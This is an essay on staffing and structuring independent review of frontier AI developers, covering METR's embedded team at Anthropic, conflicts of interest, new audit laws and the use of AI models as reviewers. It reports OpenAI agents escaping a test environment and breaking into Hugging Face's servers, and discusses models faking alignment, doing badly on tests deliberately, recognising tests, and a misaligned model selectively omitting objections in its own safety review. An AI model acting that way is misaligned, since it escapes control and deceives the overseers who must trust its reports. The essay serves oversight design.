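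A reviewer who only checked the public sentence would have to pass it, because 1.97 is less than two. Someone challenging it would object that it sounds more definite than the company's own view, but they would need the private version to know that. Revealing that "not yet two" meant "about two, and possibly more" also seems unlikely to help a rival build a better model.

### Evaluators inside the company

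METR's reviewers had to ask Anthropic for most of what they saw. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei compared this to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the proposal whether or not its competitors followed.

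Anthropic announced on 15 October that the access had begun. It said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

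Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto what they publish. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Giving up the veto is a real concession, but the November assessment shows how much a company can still withhold from the public through redaction alone.

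Working inside the company helps evaluators most in selecting evidence, because they can look for records that Anthropic did not think to send or would have preferred not to.

The METR team risks coming to think like Anthropic's staff, with whom it may share an office for months or years. Murrie's forensic experts shifted towards the side that retained them after only a brief meeting with a lawyer. The NRC has a similar problem with its resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and has traditionally moved them to another site after at most seven years. Anthropic and METR could agree on a similar limit, though a much shorter one would suit an industry that changes so quickly.

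#### Choosing the evaluators

Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong, such as when a model pretends during training to share its developer's aims. Anthropic also wants them to be independent, meaning they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR has the expertise but depends on Anthropic for the access and models it needs to do this work. The concern about Accenture, another of the chosen evaluators, is financial and more obvious. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. A consultancy that earns fees by installing Claude for its clients has a reason not to find Claude dangerous. Accenture might reduce the conflict by using separate teams for evaluation and consulting,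 but its managers would still be responsible for both.

Expertise and independence often conflict, because the people who know most about frontier models have usually worked with the companies that build them. The FDA faced the same conflict when it excluded the neurologist David Knopman from the meeting on aducanumab. Hugging Face, which is in early talks to become an evaluator, has a reason to be sceptical of AI developers because OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. According to EconoTimes, its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

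Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's choice of who reviews its risk reports. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and elect members of its board, so they have less reason than its managers to want a lenient reviewer. But this approval limits Anthropic's influence less than letting the Trust choose the reviewer would, and much less than a lottery would. In his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz noted that the Trust could have requested an external review of it but had not yet done so.

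A lottery would be difficult to run today because few organisations could review a frontier risk report, whereas Gujarat had plenty of qualified auditors. With three or four competent reviewers, the Trust could still assign them at random, or make sure that none of them reviewed the same company three times in a row.

### The case against METR as a check

In September, before the embedded team started work, Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. The essay's main objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people under audit,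 or if their managers had lived with or dated the client's managers.

METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports on companies. But a reader who learns that some staff have strong ties to a company can't tell whether those staff wrote a particular review. When the FDA lets an adviser with a financial conflict attend a meeting, it must publish the size of the interest beforehand. For each report, METR could name the reviewers who live with or are close friends with someone at the company, or say that there are none.

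Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models worth millions of dollars. Gyges also points to indirect ties to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that gets most of its own money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient, under an earlier name, funded the organisation METR split off from. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that recently gave METR ten million dollars. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that this money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

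METR lists many other donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. That rule does not cover investors, so it does not address the point about Coefficient. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If that sum includes the RAND money, the RAND money is about a seventh of it, and METR could survive without it. The free Claude tokens are harder to replace, because only Anthropic can supply them.

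METR is arguably more independent financially than an accounting firm, because it takes no fee from anybody it reviews. A company pays its own auditor, often for many years, and the auditor loses that income if the company goes elsewhere. Gujarat's old auditors worked on the same basis. But accountants work under detailed legal rules and can lose their licences for breaking them, and METR faces nothing similar.

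Gyges also objects that METR is far too small. METR had told the press it had about 35 employees, and Gyges thought only a few of them evaluated models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR's website now lists 25 technical staff, and the new money will pay for more. No auditor reads everything, and a small team can learn a lot from a good sample if the team picks it. AI can help METR search, as it helped Anthropic search 481 million transcripts, but METR would then rely on models built by the companies it is examining.

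The essay's last objection is that METR has no authority. Nobody can opt out of oversight that the law requires, but Anthropic could ask METR to leave, and Gyges expects METR's staff to behave accordingly. The essay calls this its least important objection, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that it may be the most important. The plant's power to replace its auditors was enough to make them falsify readings, even without any friendship between them. The same audit firms became more honest when they no longer had to fear being replaced and had to fear being caught by the engineers.

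Anthropic would suffer some harm to its reputation if it removed METR. It has announced the arrangement, journalists in several countries have written about it, and a sudden end would look as if the evaluators had found something. This protects METR only while it is free to say that it has lost its access and why. The silent exit in the four-company pilot removed this protection. A company that wants the public to trust its evaluators could promise to announce any reduction in their access within a few days and let them publish their own account of the reason.

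METR's record is also some evidence of its independence, since a captured reviewer would not normally publish criticism as harsh as METR's in May and October. But METR has not yet tested its relationship with Anthropic by telling the company that the risk is too high.

### Publishing the evidence

If readers could examine the evidence themselves, they would have less need to worry about METR's friendships, funding or courage. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, calls this goal "evidence transparency" in her essay arguing for investigations over verification. Outside scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to rely on their judgement on hard scientific questions.

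One of her reasons is that companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are awkward and can cause legal trouble. Another is that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but would gain much less than a company's employees from getting to powerful AI sooner. And if an evaluator announces only that the risk is low, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, so a company could get away with hiring a friendly one.

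Cotra accepted that redactions would limit how much an evaluator could publish. Six weeks after her essay appeared, Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on research acceleration so that other developers would not benefit from it. This conflicts with her first reason, that other developers should learn from such reports. The two positions are compatible for some subjects, such as how a company monitors its AI agents, because publishing that mostly helps rivals to be safer. Evidence of how those agents speed up research would mostly help rivals to go faster, but the public needs it to know how close AI is to improving itself without much human help. The most valuable evidence on that question may therefore also be the most dangerous to publish.

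When the evidence has to stay secret, a second reviewer can partly substitute for publication. Suppose METR and another team read the same confidential file, and each publishes a verdict without seeing the other's. If METR calls the risk low and the other team calls it moderate, the public learns, without seeing the file, that the verdict depends heavily on judgement. The method works poorly if the two teams trained together and have the same friends.

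Every additional reader also increases the chance of a leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can therefore have a real security reason for not wanting to hand over its most valuable secrets, but it could let a second team read the file on the company's own machines, as METR's embedded staff already can.

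### Who may talk to a reviewer

Much of what a reviewer needs to know isn't written down. METR learned about the miscommunication over Claude Opus 4's training only by asking questions. The 1972 hearing on emergency core cooling depended on government scientists willing to contradict their employer. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 made it less clear what an employee may safely tell an outside reviewer.

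After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company brought in METR to investigate how it happened. By 2 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the information they allegedly shared might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

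Both sides gave their accounts a week later (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job and that he had received no fuller explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared the company's messages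 about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

Both accounts could be largely true. An employee whose job is to help a reviewer may break company policy by telling the reviewer too much, because he thinks safety requires it. Outsiders cannot judge who was right because the relevant facts are not public: what the three disclosed, what the policy said, and what OpenAI had agreed to let METR see.

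The effect on other employees is the same whoever was right. An employee who knows of a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring now also knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving METR. If she isn't sure what she is allowed to tell METR, her safest course is to say as little as possible. METR would learn less, and its report might be more reassuring as a result.

Clear rules would help both honest employees and the company. Before a review begins, the company and the reviewer could agree in writing on which subjects staff may discuss and whether a manager must be present. Because the reviewer already has a duty of confidentiality, the agreement could also say that answering the reviewer's questions honestly does not count as a leak. If a manager thinks an employee has disclosed too much, someone outside that manager's chain of command should decide, and the reviewer should know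 that the question was raised.

METR and OpenAI continued to work together after the dismissals. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities. The embedded team at Anthropic depends much more than tests like this do on what employees are willing to say, because it will hear a good deal in casual conversation, such as over lunch, when people answer without checking the disclosure policy.

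## Staffing adversarial review of frontier AI

METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Gyges complained that the company could withdraw it. A few laws and agreements now give outside reviewers a more secure position. None of them lets an outsider who finds a flaw force the developer to respond, although some public officials can.

### Who can review a developer now

| Basis | Outside review | Check or challenge | Who can force an answer |
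|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | A yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | Check | The state's attorney general, by suing |
| EU code of practice | Tests by independent evaluators | Some challenge | The European Commission |
| EU scientific panel | Alerts about particular models | Challenge | The Commission, if it takes up the alert |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | An outside auditor of safety controls | Mostly check | Nobody outside the company |

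In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law firm Skadden summarizes the terms in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ mathematical operations. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

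The Act requires the company to follow the plan it wrote for managing catastrophic risk, and the audit checks whether it did. If a pressure-cooker company's plan said to test valves in water, an auditor would confirm that it had used water. The auditor can recommend improvements but has no clear way to make the company change a plan the auditor thinks is poor.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. According to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, private citizens cannot sue under the Act, and some related information is exempt from the state's freedom of information law. A critic who finds a flaw in a published audit must therefore rely on the attorney general to act.

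The auditor's independence is also limited. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, another law firm's summary, says the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which cannot depend on the results. But the developer still hires the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under their old system, so the auditor may worry that unfavorable findings will lose it next year's contract.

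The Act also stops developers from using contracts or company rules to prevent covered employees from disclosing violations. That would help an employee who knows the company has broken its own plan, but it may not help one who only wants to tell a reviewer that a test proves very little, since relying on a weak test is not necessarily a violation.

European law leaves more room for challenge. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, and evaluators who design their own tests may contradict the developer's conclusions. Developers can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. They can also skip them if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators can legally excuse them from outside review.

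The EU's AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" setting out their facts and reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, and evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It may eventually restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and it can fine a developer that refuses to cooperate.

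Like a contention in a nuclear licensing case, an alert has to be specific and supported. However, the panel's members do not become parties to a proceeding, so they have no hearing in which to argue the point if the Commission does nothing. They may also lack the internal documents needed to write a convincing alert, though they can ask the Commission to request them.

The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is weaker. It asks each developer to have a dedicated team manage its safety controls and an outside auditor verify that they work. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that an independent committee of the company's board would review the auditor's reports and oversee any repairs. The auditor could mount a real challenge by attacking the controls, but the accord lets the company decide whether that happens.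 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". The accord mentions future laws only vaguely.

### The skills a team needs

A good review of a frontier safety case needs at least five kinds of expertise, and few people have more than two of them.

| Skill | What it is for | Where such people mostly work |
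|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Modelling the whole system and tracing how it could do harm | Aviation, railways, nuclear power, car makers |
| Model evaluation | Judging whether a test measures what the developer says it does | AI developers, METR, Apollo Research, government institutes |
| Security | Attacking monitoring systems and other safeguards | AI developers, security firms, intelligence agencies |
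| The domain of harm | Knowing, for example, which step in making a pathogen is hard | Universities, government laboratories, SecureBio |
| Argument analysis | Finding the inference that fails | Safety consultancies, law, philosophy, intelligence analysis |

The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming shows why a mix of expertise matters. The team came from City St George's, University of London, and two small AI safety organisations. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how the team borrowed a method from car makers, who rate a hazard by how bad the harm would be, how often people are exposed to it and whether anyone could control it. The team thought that a model used throughout Google would probably rate as highly critical, and would therefore need much stronger evidence than one used by a few researchers. DeepMind had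 published no such rating, and a reviewer who had only tested language models might not have noticed that it was missing.

Conversely, a railway engineer would know to ask how a system fails, but might not suspect that an AI model could deliberately do badly on a test. The team also described "precursor" pathways, in which today's model weakens a company's safeguards and a later model exploits the weakness. To judge how likely that is, a reviewer has to understand both the company's security and how it uses one model to help train another.

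The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Its members are the companies that would be assessed, so they have some interest in setting strict standards for assessors, but the shortage is real. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says the organisation has taken steps towards working inside developers. It argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit if companies accepted this argument, but it is a good one. Acting on it would require more reviewers, since somebody has to be present during training.

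#### Pay, clearance and changing sides

AI developers can pay far more than charities or governments can, largely because they pay in shares. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, a 0.001% stake would be worth $20 million. An employee with that stake would have to sell it to meet Anthropic's conditions for an independent evaluator. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so a stock market listing could slightly increase the supply of reviewers.

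Money for salaries may not be the hardest part of staffing adversarial review. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate frontier AI, which averages at least $400 million a year between them. If a reviewer cost $1 million a year, including computing, 45 reviewers would cost about 11% of $400 million. But the money comes from a company under review and a consultancy that sells Anthropic's products, and Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

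Some reviews will also need people with security clearance. A government may know from classified intelligence which groups are trying to make a biological weapon and where they get stuck, and a reviewer who cannot see this would struggle to judge whether a model would help those groups. American clearances can take many months and normally go only to citizens, which excludes a large part of the AI research workforce. A team could have two or three cleared members who read the classified material and tell the others only what it implies for the argument, though the others would have to trust them.

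People who move between developers and reviewers bring useful knowledge, but they also bring personal ties. A reviewer who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. Banning such moves permanently would deter good people from reviewing, so a paid year off between the two jobs is a better compromise. If three of 15 reviewers left for developers each year, their year off would add about 20% to the payroll.

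### How many reviewers it would take

A rough estimate needs only four assumptions.

| Assumption | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Work per round of review | 4 person-months | The review of DeepMind's safety case |
| Rounds per report | 3 | A guess: objections, a reply to the developer's answers, and a look at the final version |
| Developers | 5 | A guess at how many would have to take part |
| Reports per developer each year | 3 | About as many as Anthropic published in 2026 |

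Multiplying them gives 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 180 person-months a year, or 15 people working full time. These reviewers would work from documents alone. Embedding a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, in each of five developers would take another 30 people.

The estimate for document reviews is very sensitive to its assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|
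| None | 15 |
| The second and third rounds take half as long as the first | 10 |
| Each reviewer has ten working months a year, after holidays and training | 18 |
| A second, independent team reviews every report | 30 |
| Each report takes three times as much work as DeepMind's | 45 |

The last row is quite plausible. DeepMind's case concerned one kind of danger from one model, while Anthropic's report of August 2026 was 186 pages long and covered several dangers. Under the original assumptions, each extra developer would add three document reviewers and six embedded ones. Cotra thinks safety standards will eventually have to apply across the industry, including internationally, which would mean adding Chinese developers and probably a lot of translation.

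Fifteen document reviewers would take up 60% of METR's 25 technical staff, and the embedded teams alone would need more than 25 people. The British government's AI Security Institute is larger, with over 100 technical staff in 2025, but most of them test models or do research. There are probably enough qualified people in the world to staff these reviews, but they are busy with other work. Illinois will add to the demand in 2028 because its auditors must have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

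#### Thirty days

Reports do not arrive evenly, so staffing the reviews is harder than meeting the annual total. Suppose a law gave reviewers 30 days between receiving a report and the model's release. Three rounds take 12 person-months, so this one report would occupy 12 people for the whole month. If the developer took three days for each of two replies, the reviewers would have 24 days left. The job would then need 15 people, and a body with 15 reviewers would have nobody free for other work.

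Fifteen reports a year, at 30 days each, require 450 days of reviewing, so some reviews must overlap. If the reports arrived at random, about 70% would arrive while another was under review. Developers often respond to one another's releases, so the reports would probably cluster more closely than that.

Adding staff would speed up a review less than proportionally, because reviewers, however many there are, need time to understand an argument before they can write good counter-cases. Twelve people cannot do in a month the thinking that one person could do in a year.

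It would be better to do most of the work before the 30 days begin. A developer's alignment tests, monitoring and oversight change less from one model to the next than the model does. The Frontier Model Forum points out that outside criticism of a test is most valuable early, when the developer can still change it. An embedded team could study these all year, and the reviewers could spend the 30 days on what was new. But reviewers who had already accepted most of the argument for an earlier model might be slow to notice that it no longer held for a larger one.

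### Four ways to organise the work

A government could employ the challengers itself, in a permanent team separate from the officials who deal with developers every day. Israel's military intelligence organises its official dissenters in much the same way. Such a team would be best at keeping secrets, because governments already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Government hiring and pay would make the team slow to build, but once it existed it would work quickly, because it would know each developer's systems before a report arrived.

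A government review team would not depend on developers for money, and a law could guarantee its access. But its own government could capture it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear power interfered with regulating it. A government that wants its companies to build advanced AI first may not want to hear that they should wait. The law would have to let the team disclose at least that it had objected, and protect its budget for several years at a time.

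The second possibility is to copy Gujarat, where a third party assigned auditors to factories and paid them from a central pool. Illinois can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act, according to Levi and colleagues. Legislators could extend those fees to pay for the audits and let the state assign the auditors. Anthropic and Accenture could likewise put some of their billions into a fund that neither controls.

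A pool protects reviewers from a developer that might stop paying them. It does less to limit the influence of friendship, because a lottery among four organisations whose staff all know one another will rarely select strangers. It also gives more people access to confidential information. METR (2026) counted the attacks on its own systems as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Pool members would also need time to learn how each company works, so assigning a team for two years rather than for one report would save time.

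Intervenors are the hardest reviewers to capture because nobody appoints them, and they can include people whom no company or agency would choose. But open admission also lets in competitors, and a rival developer might object mainly to delay a release or to learn how the model works. Courts sometimes handle secret evidence by showing it to lawyers and experts with clearance, who may not tell their clients what they saw. An intervenor's expert could read a safety case on the same terms, though each person admitted adds to the risk of a leak.

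The process would also be slow. Even the fastest of the NRC's new tracks takes about five months, and a developer may have replaced the model by then. Hearings would suit questions that affect every developer and last for years, such as how far to trust a good result on an alignment test when the model may have recognised the test. Much of the evidence on that is public or could be, and the hearing on emergency core cooling showed that intervenors can be effective on a general question like this. Developers could keep releasing models in the meantime, as the AEC kept licensing reactors, which would be a drawback if such results turned out to be unreliable.

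The remaining design is a standing committee like the one on reactor safeguards, which must by law review every new power reactor. A committee can keep secrets fairly well because it has few members. It could meet inside a 30-day window if it scheduled its meetings around releases. But a dozen part-time experts cannot do 12 person-months of work on each report, so they would depend on other people's analysis. The committee would also be open to capture through appointments, especially since most experts in the field have worked for a developer or would like to. A government can also shrink a committee it dislikes.

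A committee would be more useful as a judge than as a challenger, because it could decide which objections are serious without having raised them. It could also settle disputes over secrecy. For example, a committee that read the full text of METR's November assessment could have ruled on whether each of Anthropic's redactions was necessary.

These designs work better together. A team inside the developer could gather the evidence, a team from the pool could write the counter-case, and the committee could decide which objections the developer must answer before release. Intervenors could contest the general methods on a slower schedule. Developers still need to be given a duty to answer, because hiring more reviewers cannot replace it.

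### AI systems as challengers

If AI could do much of this work, 15 reviewers might be plenty. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* found in 2024 that the model handled the notation of eliminative argumentation well and could generate several kinds of defeater. GPT-4 Turbo is far behind today's models, so this result is best read as a minimum for what AI can do now. But this early study did not show that a model can find the objections that matter.

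Assessing objections takes more work than producing them. Suppose a model generates 400 objections to a risk report and 20 are sound. If a person needs an hour to assess each objection, sorting them takes 400 hours, or about two and a half months of full-time work. That is more than half the time the DeepMind reviewers spent on their whole review. A model that generated 40 objections, 15 of them sound, would be much more useful even though it found fewer flaws.

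Barrett and colleagues suggest choosing which defeaters to investigate first based on how much each one would lower confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve. They designed this method for developers, but a reviewer with 400 machine-written objections could use it just as well. A model could do the first sorting, but the reviewers would then need to plant a few serious flaws and check whether the model ranked them near the top.

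The same paper replaces human experts with language models in the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a probability separately, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. Barrett and colleagues used the models to estimate how likely various defeaters were in an argument about cyberattacks. Anybody can rerun such a panel and read its reasoning, which is rarely possible with human experts. But a panel can give the same wrong answer every time, and if all its "experts" are copies of one model, they may share the same blind spots.

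A developer whose models can write a 500-page safety case in an afternoon could overwhelm human reviewers without meaning to, so some reviewers will need AI just to keep up.

#### A model that judges its own case

Anthropic's August 2026 report included Claude's own review of the risk assessment, but a rough calculation shows that Claude's approval should count for little.

To use invented numbers, suppose an aligned Claude would approve the assessment with 90% probability because it thinks the argument is good, and a misaligned Claude that was hiding its aims would approve it with 95% probability because it had an additional reason to. On the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for weighing evidence, Claude's approval would then score (0.90 − 0.95) / (0.90 + 0.95), or about −0.03, which is very slightly worse than no evidence.

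Claude's objections are more valuable because a person can verify them. If Claude points out that a survey counted a blank answer as a "no", the reviewer can check the survey, regardless of Claude's motives. The danger is that a misaligned model could list thirty small, correct objections and omit the large one, and the reviewers would think it had been admirably strict.

Using a model related to Claude as the reviewer does not solve the problem. An older model from the same company has had similar training and may have helped produce the newer model's training data. If that training gave both models the same fault, the older one may not recognize it as a fault. Even without a shared fault, both models may find the same kinds of argument convincing because they learned from the same examples.

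A model from another company would be a better choice, though not a fully independent one, since most developers train on much of the same public text. Anthropic also would not want to send its most confidential files to a competitor's servers. The reviewers could instead run a model with downloadable weights on a secure machine with no internet connection. It might be less capable than the best models, but no confidential files would have to leave the building.

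Reviewers could also test a model for favouritism. They would write several hundred short safety cases, each with a planted flaw, and make two versions of each that differ only in whether the system is Claude or a rival's model. If Claude finds 75% of the flaws in the cases about the rival and 55% in the cases about itself, it should not review its own family of models. Equal results would be only mildly reassuring, because Claude might recognise the test, and a model that was hiding something would then have reason to treat the two versions alike.
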